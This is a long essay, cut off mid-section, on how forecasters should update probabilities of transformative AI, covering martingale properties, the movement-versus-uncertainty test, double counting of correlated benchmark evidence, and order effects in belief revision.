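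Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that forecasters should usually expect their estimates to move towards whichever outcome they already think more likely, since the evidence should point that way if they are right. Someone who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election in January 2022 should have expected most later news to favour him. In Lewis's illustration, favourable news raises the estimate to 63% and unfavourable news lowers it to 54%, so the expected change is zero if favourable news is twice as likely as unfavourable news.

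The running example is an exception. The forecaster thinks transformative AI by 2035 is unlikely but expects the next result to raise its probability. Carlsmith gives a similar case, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8%. After a mile they will probably have seen no sign, which will raise the chance to 10%. They therefore expect to become more worried about something they also expect not to happen. But the rise they can predict is only two points. If a passenger jumps to 50% on seeing no sign, the missing sign doesn't justify the other 40 points.

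### How many small revisions to expect

A martingale can move in many small steps or a few large ones. Thomas Kwa argued for small steps in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Like Carlsmith's essay, it is about catastrophe from AI. If a probability starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time, it takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five revisions a week.

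Kwa's calculation uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If a forecast starts at 50%, its final value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the variance of that value is 0.5², or 0.25. Each one-point step has a variance of 0.01², or 0.0001. In a martingale, the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the final value, so the forecast takes an average of 0.25/0.0001, or 2,500, steps to reach 0 or 1. If it starts at 30%, the final variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and the average is 2,100 steps.

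Kwa thought an ideal market price would move by a point or more in perhaps half of all weeks. He didn't think real forecasters should revise four or five times a week, because some evidence comes in larger pieces and few people start at exactly 50%.

A commenter named Lawrence objected to the assumption of equal steps. The number of steps needed falls with the square of their size, so ten-point steps would reach certainty after only 25 on average. The average can also mislead, because a forecaster at 1% needs 99 one-point steps on average but half the time reaches zero on the first. And evidence can arrive almost all at once. If someone's 50% comes from thinking that catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next ten years and impossible afterwards, and they expect no warning signs, their estimate will fall by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and change sharply only if they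 see the catastrophe happen.

Kwa replied that the conclusion holds even if the revisions vary a fair amount in size. The S&P 500 share index often moves by 1% in a week, although it moves by 10% in a week a couple of times a decade. In a later joint statement, the two agreed that some models imply a one-point revision in most weeks and others don't, and that Lawrence's extreme case almost never describes a well-informed forecaster. Kwa thought people could reasonably make many small revisions about AI. Lawrence was unsure whether most people should, though he found it plausible for those who learn a lot about AI in an average week.

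They also advised against trying to make a one-point revision every week, because fixating on individual news articles is a bad way to forecast. In practice, this advice matters more than the 2,500 figure, which is the average number of steps if the evidence comes in one-point pieces and eventually settles the question. A forecaster can't use that figure to judge whether this week's evidence was worth a point. One reader of Kwa's post noticed that their estimate often moved by five points within one to three weeks. By the same arithmetic, they should have expected about 100 such moves in ten years, or somewhat less than one a month, and they concluded that they were revising too much. This is a reasonable use of the calculation because it prompts a closer look at the reasons for each move, whereas a weekly quota would lead to moves made without reasons.

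### Whether to "update all the way"

A forecaster whose probability has been climbing for years may hear the advice to "just update all the way", meaning to notice the trend and jump to where it is heading. Yudkowsky, who named the rule, encouraged this view in a Facebook post that Lewis disputes. He described better Bayesians as people who watch others drift slowly toward views they themselves jumped to years earlier.

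*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a case in which updating all the way is bad advice. A forecaster believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody works out how to align it, which could happen at any time. Each month without a solution slightly raises the chance of catastrophe, while a convincing solution would cut it to almost nothing. The forecaster's estimate can therefore keep rising slightly until someone finds a solution, and still be correct at every step.

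The running example can produce the same pattern. Suppose the forecaster watches five tests of the same kind, whose results are independent of one another given whether transformative AI is coming by 2035. If models pass all five, the estimate rises from 30% to 34%, 38%, 43%, 47% and 52%. The forecaster should have given this streak about a 34% chance at the outset, so it isn't especially surprising. If models fail the sixth test, the estimate falls back to 30%, because the failure's ratio of 0.4 cancels five successes at 1.2 each. Someone looking at the graph after the fifth test might urge the forecaster to go straight to 90%, but that would ignore the possibility of a failure, which kept the estimate at 52%.

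Forecasters who make large revisions early can look impressive for a long time. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is 90% and correctly calibrated, so that nine of the ten events happen. An overconfident forecaster says 99% on all of them. If evidence arrives gradually, the consensus will move towards that forecaster nine times out of ten, which makes them look prescient. Yet their Brier score, a measure of squared error, is worse than the consensus score (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better), because the one miss raises it by more than the nine successes lower it.

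Drift can also come from counting the same evidence more than once. A commenter on the same LessWrong post describes a person who hears several acquaintances, one after another, announce a new belief based on the same evidence. Each announcement deserves some weight, but someone who treats them as fully independent will end up with too high a probability. Extrapolating the upward trend would make the error worse, and the right correction is to undo some of the earlier revisions.

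Sometimes a forecaster should make a large revision all at once. They might give transformative AI a low probability for one specific reason, such as believing that AI systems can't carry out long projects. Once a system clearly does so, they should move immediately to the estimate they would have held without that belief. Raising the estimate a few points at a time would delay a conclusion they have already accepted.

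These cases look the same on a graph of the estimates, but a forecaster can tell them apart by asking what they expect to believe later and with what probability. Suppose someone at 30% thinks there is an 80% chance that they will be at 40% next year and a 20% chance that they will be at 25%. The average is 37%, so that should be their estimate now. They shouldn't move all the way to 40%, because the last three points depend on evidence they haven't seen yet.

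To an outsider, steady drift is still weak evidence that a forecaster revises too slowly. If drift is twice as common among sluggish forecasters as among good ones, someone who thought a forecaster equally likely to be either should now think there is a two-thirds chance that the forecaster is sluggish. Lewis recommends settling the matter with a track record over many questions, though nobody has one for transformative AI. If a forecaster is too slow, more than 80% of the events they call 80% likely will happen, and the gap will grow with their later revisions of each question.

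Extrapolating from changes in forecast dates has worked out badly at least once. A reader commenting on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) fitted a straight line to Metaculus's AGI forecasts and found that the predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier each year, which implied that AGI would arrive on October 9, 2025. Fitting only the forecasts from 2022 onwards gave a rate of 16 years per year and an arrival date of October 31, 2023. Another reader suspected that the forecasts had dropped steeply once, in early 2022, and then stayed nearly flat, so there was no trend to extend. Both dates passed, and in early 2026 the Metaculus median was still about 2033.

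### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test from the martingale property that requires only the estimates. Someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something and so growing more certain.

They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes a few lines. If an estimate goes from *p* to *q*, then

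movement = (*q* − *p*)²

fall in uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Before the evidence arrives, the expected value of *q* is *p*, so the expected value of the last line is zero. The same holds at every later step, so it also holds for the whole series.

In their simplest example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both will be heads. The estimate starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16.

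| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16. None of them has exactly that movement, so a single forecaster's movement can differ from the average even if their revisions are coherent.

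All the uncertainty disappears when a question resolves, so the total expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start. A forecaster at 30% should expect total movement of 0.21 by the end of 2035, however the evidence arrives. Kwa's count of small steps is a special case in which he divided the starting uncertainty by the square of the step size. The first result in the running example has an expected movement of about 0.006, or 3% of the total.

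The test must square each change before adding them up, so one four-point change counts as four times as much movement as four one-point changes. Adding up the unsquared sizes would not work, because the back-and-forth changes of a Bayesian who receives evidence in tiny pieces can add up to any total.

Suppose a forecaster's estimates of the probability of transformative AI by 2035 are 30, 34, 38, 33, 41, 36 and 44%. The changes are 4, 4, −5, 8, −5 and 8 points. Their squares sum to 210, or a movement of 0.021 on the probability scale. Movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, but uncertainty rose from 0.210 to 0.246, a fall of −0.036. The excess movement is therefore 0.021 − (−0.036) = 0.057.

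The forecaster has changed their mind six times and ended up less sure than before, which is a very ordinary result even though it looks bad. Any estimate that climbs from 30% towards 50% becomes more uncertain, and a Bayesian at 30% may have up to a 68% chance (30/44) of reaching 44% at some point. The average across all possible futures is still 30%, because the estimate falls towards zero in other futures that this one series doesn't show.

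Only very large movement could show that a single forecaster's revisions are incoherent. Augenblick and Rabin derive a bound under which a Bayesian who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of ever accumulating movement above about 2.5, which would take some 250 swings of ten points each. The bound is cautious, and they think the true limit is much lower (about 1.3 for someone starting at 50%, where their bound gives 2.7). The movement in the invented series is well below even that lower limit.

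Too little movement can never show that a single forecaster's revisions are incoherent. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he makes none, an observer's estimate that he will win rises by a tiny amount each day until it reaches 100%, with almost no movement in total. A forecaster whose estimate rises smoothly for a decade could be doing the same thing.

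The test becomes useful when it pools many series, because different series show different possible outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin suggest pooling enough series for a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 140 series like the invented one. When they pooled forecasts from thousands of real forecasters, they found too much movement. The standard version of the test also requires independent series, which is a serious problem for forecasts of transformative AI. If a hundred people estimate the chance of the same milestone by 2035, they are all reacting to the same few models, and their estimates may all rise together for good reasons. Pooling works better across many different questions.

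Excess movement can have several causes. In Augenblick and Rabin's simple models, people who overreact to new evidence or neglect what they knew before show too much movement, and people who underreact show too little. Noise also adds movement. If each of the invented forecaster's estimates had a random error of about three points, the errors would add 0.011 to the expected movement, half of what the series shows. Greenblatt reported that his numbers had shifted in a week merely because he had thought about them more, which suggests that errors of this size are realistic.

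A forecaster can also pass the test and be badly wrong. Someone who misses half the evidence but interprets the rest correctly will still satisfy the equation on average.

### Why median dates escape the test

Most published forecasts of AGI are dates. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* concludes that people who state a timeline usually mean the median. The AI Futures Project's record of how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts have changed since 2018 also consists of medians. The movement test doesn't work on a record of median dates.

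Medians don't have to satisfy conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and will soon learn which it is. Their median today is 2030. The average of their possible later medians is 0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2060, or 2042. They can expect their median to move later by an average of twelve years without having made any mistake.

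The size of a change in the median is also a poor measure of how far the forecaster's probabilities moved. Someone who gives AGI a 49% chance by 2035 and a 51% chance by 2050 has a median between those years. A finding that adds two percentage points to each probability moves the median to before 2035. A reader who sees only the median dates might think the forecaster had changed their mind dramatically.

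Using the mean instead of the median doesn't fix the test. Anyone who gives some chance to AGI never arriving has an infinite or undefined mean date. A mean conditional on AGI arriving does obey the conservation rule, provided that it is finite and the condition stays fixed, but there is still no natural scale for its movement. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so a series that jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 and back a hundred times is almost impossible for a Bayesian. For the expected value of some other quantity, Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series can be highly likely if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A mean date that swings by twenty years might therefore reflect poor judgement or a reasonable response to evidence about outcomes centuries apart.

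The expected movement in a mean equals the expected fall in variance, so the test could still work for a forecaster who published both. Capping the dates would also help. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster reports a mean of 2045 for "the year AGI arrives, or 2100 if it hasn't arrived by then". Another result from Augenblick and Rabin limits the expected movement to (2100 − 2045) × (2045 − 2026), or 1,045 squared years. That allows about ten swings of ten years each, so even this version of the test would rarely detect excessive revision. A probability for a fixed date determines its own variance, so its successive values are enough for the test.

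## Counting the same evidence twice

The running estimate rose from 30% to 52% after five successful tests in a row, but that calculation assumed the results were independent of one another given whether transformative AI is coming by 2035. Findings about AI are rarely independent in this way. Within a few weeks, a strong new model can set records on a dozen benchmarks, steepen a trend line and prompt several well-known forecasters to revise their dates. A forecaster who raises the estimate for each of these is counting the evidence from one model many times.

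### The second finding's ratio depends on the first

When two findings arrive, Bayes' rule needs the likelihood ratio of both together. That ratio is a product:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not H and E₁)]

The last factor is the ratio of the second finding's probabilities in the early and late worlds, given the first finding. Double counting means using the ratio for the second finding without taking the first into account.

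Suppose models take two tests that need nearly the same skill. The probability of passing either test alone is the usual 90% in the early world and 75% in the late one, a ratio of 1.2. But a model that has passed one test has a 97% chance of passing the other in the early world and a 95% chance in the late one. The second success therefore has a ratio of 97/95, or about 1.02, and should raise the estimate from 34.0% to 34.4%. Using 1.2 again would raise it to 38%.

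The error grows with the number of findings. If five arrive and the first has a ratio of 1.2, the result depends on what each later one adds:

| Ratio of each later finding, given the earlier ones | Combined ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (independent) | 2.49 | 52% |
| 1.1 | 1.76 | 43% |
| 1.02 | 1.30 | 36% |
| 1 (complete overlap) | 1.20 | 34% |

Two findings overlap if they would still tend to occur together once the forecaster knew whether transformative AI was near, for example because one training run produced both. Findings that tend to occur together don't always overlap, because each may simply be more likely if transformative AI is near, which is what makes them evidence.

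### Benchmarks that rise together

Google's launch table for Gemini 3 showed the model ahead on nineteen benchmarks. Treating each of these results as an independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise an estimate from 30% to 93%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the same table to introduce the finding that a single dimension accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores, even though the benchmarks supposedly measure different things.

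Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of this agreement is trivial, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, and the data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

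In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to separate general ability from release date. The data covered 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting), all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Adjusting for release date cut this to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to show that the drop was real.

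Four of the twelve benchmarks test paid professional work or multi-step use of tools. Zhu's most useful result for a forecaster is that the average of a model's other eleven scores predicted 77% of the variance in its scores on these four. A forecaster who has already revised their estimate on eleven scores should therefore be able to predict most of the twelfth, and should revise again only on the part they would have got wrong.

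*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its scores came from the website Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so it adds much less evidence than a study with fresh data would.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Either way, Gemini 3's nineteen records share a cause, whether it is an ability or a budget. The difference matters for future progress because in the contingent world developers must pay separately for each improvement, including any that transformative AI still needs. Success on an unusual task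 that nobody trained for would help to distinguish the two worlds, so it deserves more weight than a twentieth record of the usual kind.

### A result that is already in the trend

News about a model tends to arrive in stages. The company announces it, users report their impressions, and some weeks later METR publishes the model's time horizon. A forecaster who raised their probability of transformative AI at launch had, in effect, already guessed what METR would find. METR's result is new evidence only to the extent that it differs from that guess, so a forecaster who responds to the whole result counts the model twice.

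Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can also count the same evidence twice if they refit the trend to include a new AI model's result, then move their forecast a little further because the model performed so well. The second adjustment needs a reason beyond the result already included in the fit.

### Other people's revisions

A respected forecaster's revision is often based on evidence the reader already has. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR estimated Anthropic's pace. Anyone who had already revised their own forecast because of that estimate should have given the group's revision little further weight. It deserved some, because the group knows the subject well and may have judged the estimate's reliability better than most readers could. If the group had moved much further than the estimate seemed to warrant, its revision would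 have been substantial new evidence.

People are bad at telling independent evidence from repeated evidence, even when they can see the overlap. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles, each citing a different expert, and one unfavourable article. A second group read the same five, except that all the favourable ones cited the same expert. A third read only one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, confidence was 15 points higher in the first group than in the third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant.

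Most participants could pick out the experts they had read about, and the result was the same among those who identified every one correctly, so the result wasn't simply due to people missing the repetition. Participants might reasonably have assumed that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials. To test this, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with essays by students, who couldn't have checked anything. With the essays, the gap between separate and repeated sources was 1 point.

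The effect has a limit. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), showed people up to ten supporting social media posts about genetically modified crops. Four posts citing one expert raised confidence about as much as four citing different experts. Beyond four, more posts raised confidence only if they cited new experts. This is only mildly reassuring for forecasters. People who post about AI timelines may not say which result changed their minds, so ten forecasters who all reacted to one METR estimate can look like ten separate experts.

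### Experiments on correlated numbers

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people correct for overlapping evidence when they have the information to do so. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased guess. One group saw all four guesses. The other group saw A's guess and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. They could therefore work out the other three guesses with simple arithmetic.

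In one task the guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's high guess counts toward all four. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, always in the direction that double counting would produce.

Enke and Zimmermann also scored each participant from 0, for fully correcting the overlap, to 1, for taking the averages at face value. According to their appendix, the median was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the other. Most participants scored near 0 or near 1. Tripling the stakes made participants spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error.

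Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. All participants had passed a quiz on calculating such averages. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, and it returned when Enke and Zimmermann added more messages without making the calculation harder. Most participants answered correctly when they switched between overlapping and independent guesses, and so had to notice which they were seeing.

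The study's participants were students, and they were not forecasting AI. Professional forecasters may do better, but they face many more messages, and no one tells them how the messages overlap. The switching result suggests that the useful step is noticing the common source, which is easier for forecasters who record the source of each revision.

Double counting in these tasks made answers vary too much but didn't push them up or down on average, because A's guess was as likely to be too low as too high. Errors are less likely to cancel out with AI news. If a result spread because it was striking, it is a biased sample, and counting it five times pushes the estimate in one direction.

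### Using an old argument against each new objection

A forecaster can also count evidence twice by bringing up old evidence again when weighing new evidence. In Yudkowsky's *One Argument Against An Army*, the people of Freedonia have three reasons to think that neighbouring Sylvania is causing meteor strikes on their cities. Someone objects that Sylvania trades heavily with Freedonia. The Freedonians recite their three reasons, decide that three outweigh one, and keep their belief. Someone else objects that Sylvania has no space programme, and they repeat the same three reasons. They feel more certain after every exchange, although all the new evidence counts against their belief.

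Suppose a forecaster's 30% already includes three arguments for short timelines, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A new objection with a ratio of 0.8 should lower the estimate to about 26%. If the forecaster reviews the three arguments while weighing the objection and counts them again, the combined ratio becomes 1.2³ × 0.8, or 1.38, and the estimate rises to 37%. If the forecaster repeats this mistake for each of three independent objections of this strength, the estimate reaches 53% when it should have fallen to 18%.

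Sceptics can do the same in the other direction. Someone who lowered their estimate years ago because benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work may cite this again after each new record. The point justifies giving each record a ratio closer to 1, and so raising the estimate by less, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate again.

### The reasons given in April 2026

The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update shows how hard it can be to separate reasons in practice. The group attributed its shorter timelines to a faster time-horizon trend, the impressiveness of Claude Opus 4.6, growing revenue, progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario, and the views of researchers at AI companies. It didn't present these reasons as independent, and most of them reflect one development, which it summarized as AI coding agents progressing faster than it had expected over the previous three to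 five months. Together they are much weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

The faster trend itself had three sources: METR's re-measurement of existing models, newly tested models, and the group's further analysis of old data. METR (2026) had just revised its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days (5.4 months) to 131 days (4.3 months) without any AI system having improved. Two versions of GPT-4 now had estimated horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, and GPT-5's was 55% longer, so the line between them was steeper. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. The re-measurement alone could account for most of these changes, which leaves a smaller role for the other two sources. Because all three went into one number,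 the doubling time, the group had less opportunity to count them separately.

Opus 4.6 entered the forecast twice, as a new point on the trend and as a reason for Kokotajlo to lower the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need (at 80% success, not 50%). This may be double counting. The measured horizon shows how long a task the model can do, while using the model may show how much real work a given horizon is worth. If Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon would suggest, the second revision was sound. If Kokotajlo was just impressed by a very capable model, he counted the same evidence twice. The only reason given in the update is "impressiveness". In his favour, METR reported in February 2026 that models had nearly exhausted its revised tasks, so the measured horizon may have missed some of what the best models could do.

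Revenue probably rose largely because coding agents improved, which also lengthened the time horizon. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. That is still some additional evidence, since customers were paying for real work, which METR's tasks may not represent well. Anthropic's total revenue is weaker evidence because it kept growing tenfold a year, as anyone who trusted that trend already expected.

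The comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario overlaps more with the other items on the list than any of them do with each other. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure partly repeats two other items, time horizons and revenue, but it also includes company valuations, computing power, a coding benchmark, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these additional measures, only computing power was mostly on pace, while OpenAI's valuation, the coding benchmark and the research speed-up were all behind. The comparison doesn't repeat the point about Opus 4.6, because it covers events only up to the end of 2025. Even a 65% pace implied an Automated Coder in 2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's previous median, so the comparison gave him some reason to move it earlier, but it gave much less reason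 to someone who had already counted the time horizons and revenue.

Researchers at AI companies see the same public models as everyone else, but they also see unreleased ones, so their views can contain new information. AI Futures Project said that some researchers it respected still expected automated AI research sooner than it did. This is weak evidence, because those researchers were repeating an old prediction and the group chose to mention them while acknowledging that many others expect it later. The group gave these views little weight, which seems right. In a reply to a reader, it confirmed that it changes its forecasts a lot in response to how impressive new models are and only slightly in response to opinions inside the companies.

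This doesn't prove that the group changed its estimate too much. The risk of double counting is greater for a reader who had already raised their estimate in response to Opus 4.6 and METR's new trend, then raised it again after reading the update because five reasons seemed like a lot of evidence.

### Whether three methods agreed independently

The three versions of the group's August 2026 model, based on time horizons, revenue and "coding uplift" (how many times faster AI makes programmers), gave basically the same answer. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently", and took this as some reason to be more confident. He had guessed the inputs for each method before calculating the dates.

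The three dates were separate guesses, but the methods behind them were not independent. All three methods use the same model and its assumptions about future computing power and software progress. If those assumptions are too optimistic, all three dates will be too early, though they may still agree. The methods also rely on related events. For uplift, Kokotajlo drew partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 1.25 times, then at 4 times seven months later. The revenue method follows the leading AI developer, and the group's main evidence for it was Anthropic's rapid growth. A burst of progress in Anthropic's coding models would therefore make all three dates earlier.

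The agreement between the methods is still some evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast. Each method needs its own guess about what level would mark an Automated Coder, such as a 20-fold uplift, and his guesses could easily have produced dates ten years apart. Since they didn't, a fault in one method, such as unrepresentative tasks in METR's tests, is less likely to be distorting his forecast.

How much confidence this justifies depends on how much the methods share errors. Suppose each method's date has a typical error (a standard deviation) of two years. If the errors were independent, the average of the three dates would have a typical error of 1.2 years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, it would be 1.8 years, barely better than using one method. The 0.7 is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure.

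The comparison with *AI 2027* gave a similar date, which Kokotajlo called another interesting convergence. This comparison was even less independent, because the group's measure of pace had included time horizons, revenue and uplift from the start. But it moved his forecast by only a month, so any double counting had little effect.

The forecasters also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. The forecasters influenced one another as well. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

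His colleague Brendan Halstead used the same three methods but ended up *less* confident than the model. He cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems. That seems the better response when methods have so much in common, because their agreement is little evidence against errors they share.

### Findings that are only partly old

A forecaster who has learned to look for overlap can overdo it and dismiss every new result as "already in the trend". If each of the four later findings in the table above really has a ratio of 1.1, someone who ignores them all will stay at 34% when the evidence supports 43%, which is about as large an error as going to 52%.

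Benchmarks do contain some information that a single index misses. Zhu found that describing models by three factors instead of one average raised the share of variance predicted on the professional-work benchmarks from 77% to 81%. This small gain became a loss under a different family of statistical methods, though those methods fitted the data worse. Epoch AI also found a weak second dimension, on which high-scoring models were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and perhaps mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

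A different kind of evidence can add much more. It was hard to predict from the high index scores of late 2026 that none of the six models Epoch AI tested would meet Epoch's own standard for staff work.

Some findings matter only because of an earlier one. Suppose that in either world there was a 25% chance that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, and that a leak guaranteed a pass. The forecaster had allowed for this when setting the probabilities of success at 90% and 75%. On its own, learning that nothing leaked would be no evidence about transformative AI. After a success, the same finding has a likelihood ratio of 1.08 and raises the estimate from 34% to 36%, because leaks would account for a larger share of the successes in the late world.

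Overlap also makes failures more informative. In the example of two similar tests, a model that has passed the first has only a 3% chance of failing the second in the early world and a 5% chance in the late one. A second success barely changes the estimate, but a failure has a ratio of 0.6 and lowers it from 34% to 24%. A forecaster who ignores the second test because it measures the same skill would miss that update if the model failed.

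## Why the order of the evidence can change the result

If a forecaster who starts at 30% learns that a model has passed one test and then that it has failed a similar one, the estimate rises to 34% and then falls to 24%. If the forecaster learns of the failure first, the estimate falls to 15% and then rises to 24%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same final estimate in either order, but people often reach a different estimate depending on which result they hear first.

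### Why exact updating ignores order

A success counts for more when it follows a failure than when it comes first. A model that has failed one test has a 27% chance of passing the other in the early world and a 15% chance in the late one, a ratio of 1.8. A success that comes first has a ratio of 1.2. A failure has a ratio of 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it follows a success. The combined ratio is 0.72 in either order (1.2 × 0.6 or 0.4 × 1.8), because "passed test A and failed test B" describes the same event whichever result the forecaster hears first.

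When findings are independent, even each finding's individual ratio stays the same in any order. Five tests can produce 32 sequences of passes and failures but only six final estimates, one for each number of passes. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) derives the same property for someone who chooses each new observation as well as possible.

### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known model of how people depart from this in 1992. It assumes that people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the basic step as

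C_k = C_(k−1) + w_k × [s(e_k) − R]

C_k is the belief after the *k*th item of evidence, and s(e_k) is the strength of that item, from −1 to 1. R is a reference point, which is zero when someone is judging whether a claim is true. The weight w_k is C_(k−1) for unfavourable evidence and 1 − C_(k−1) for favourable evidence. Favourable evidence therefore closes some fraction of the gap between the current belief and 1, and unfavourable evidence closes some fraction of the gap to 0. The more strongly someone believes a claim, the more unfavourable evidence lowers the belief and the less favourable evidence raises it, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT* as a contrast or surprise effect.

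Suppose a forecaster at 30% hears one good and one bad finding, each with a strength of 0.2. If the good one comes first, it closes 20% of the gap to 100% and the estimate rises to 44%. The bad one then takes away a fifth of that, leaving 35%. In the other order, the estimate falls to 24% and then rises to 39%. Whichever finding comes last has more influence, which is called a recency effect. (When the first has more influence, it is a primacy effect.)

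The four-point difference would be the same for any starting estimate. For a good finding of strength *a* and a bad one of strength *b*, the difference is *a* × *b*, so order matters more when the conflicting findings are stronger. Order makes no difference if all the findings point the same way. For example, two good findings of strength 0.2 and 0.1 shrink the 70-point gap to 70 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50.4 points, in either order.

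The rule is not Bayesian because the likelihood ratio it gives a finding depends on the forecaster's current estimate. The good finding has a ratio of about 1.8 when the forecaster is at 30% and 2.0 when they are at 24%. If good and bad findings of this strength keep alternating, the estimate eventually swings between 44% and 56%, whether the forecaster began at 5% or 95%. A forecaster who began at 5% would therefore end up near 50% without having seen any net evidence for transformative AI.

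Hogarth and Einhorn had a separate equation for people who judge only once, at the end of the sequence:

C_k = C_0 + w_k × [s(e_1, …, e_k) − R]

Here the person first combines all the evidence and then adjusts the initial belief once. In the worked case the two findings cancel and the estimate stays at 30%. But Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to treat the first item as their starting point and adjust too little for the rest, so they predicted primacy for short, simple sequences. They thought that people given complicated evidence would revise step by step even when asked for a single judgement, and so would show recency again. They also expected long sequences to push people towards primacy, because people pay less attention to later items.

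Another explanation for recency is that people give too little weight to what they already believed. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, an experiment in which people guess which box a series of beads comes from, the model is

log posterior odds = ω₁ × log prior odds + ω₂ × log likelihood ratio

A Bayesian has both weights equal to 1. If ω₁ is 0.9, the weight of everything learned earlier shrinks by a tenth with each new bead, so after eight beads the first counts for 48% as much as the last. Changing ω₂ makes every revision larger or smaller but creates no order effect. A forecaster who consistently overreacts to each finding will therefore reach the same wrong estimate whatever order the findings arrive in.

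### What the experiments found

*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) reports the most informative test, because the same people saw the same evidence in different orders. A computer picked one of two decks, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. Participants saw four cards drawn from it, with replacement, and after each card gave the probability that the cards came from each deck. Earlier cards stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them.

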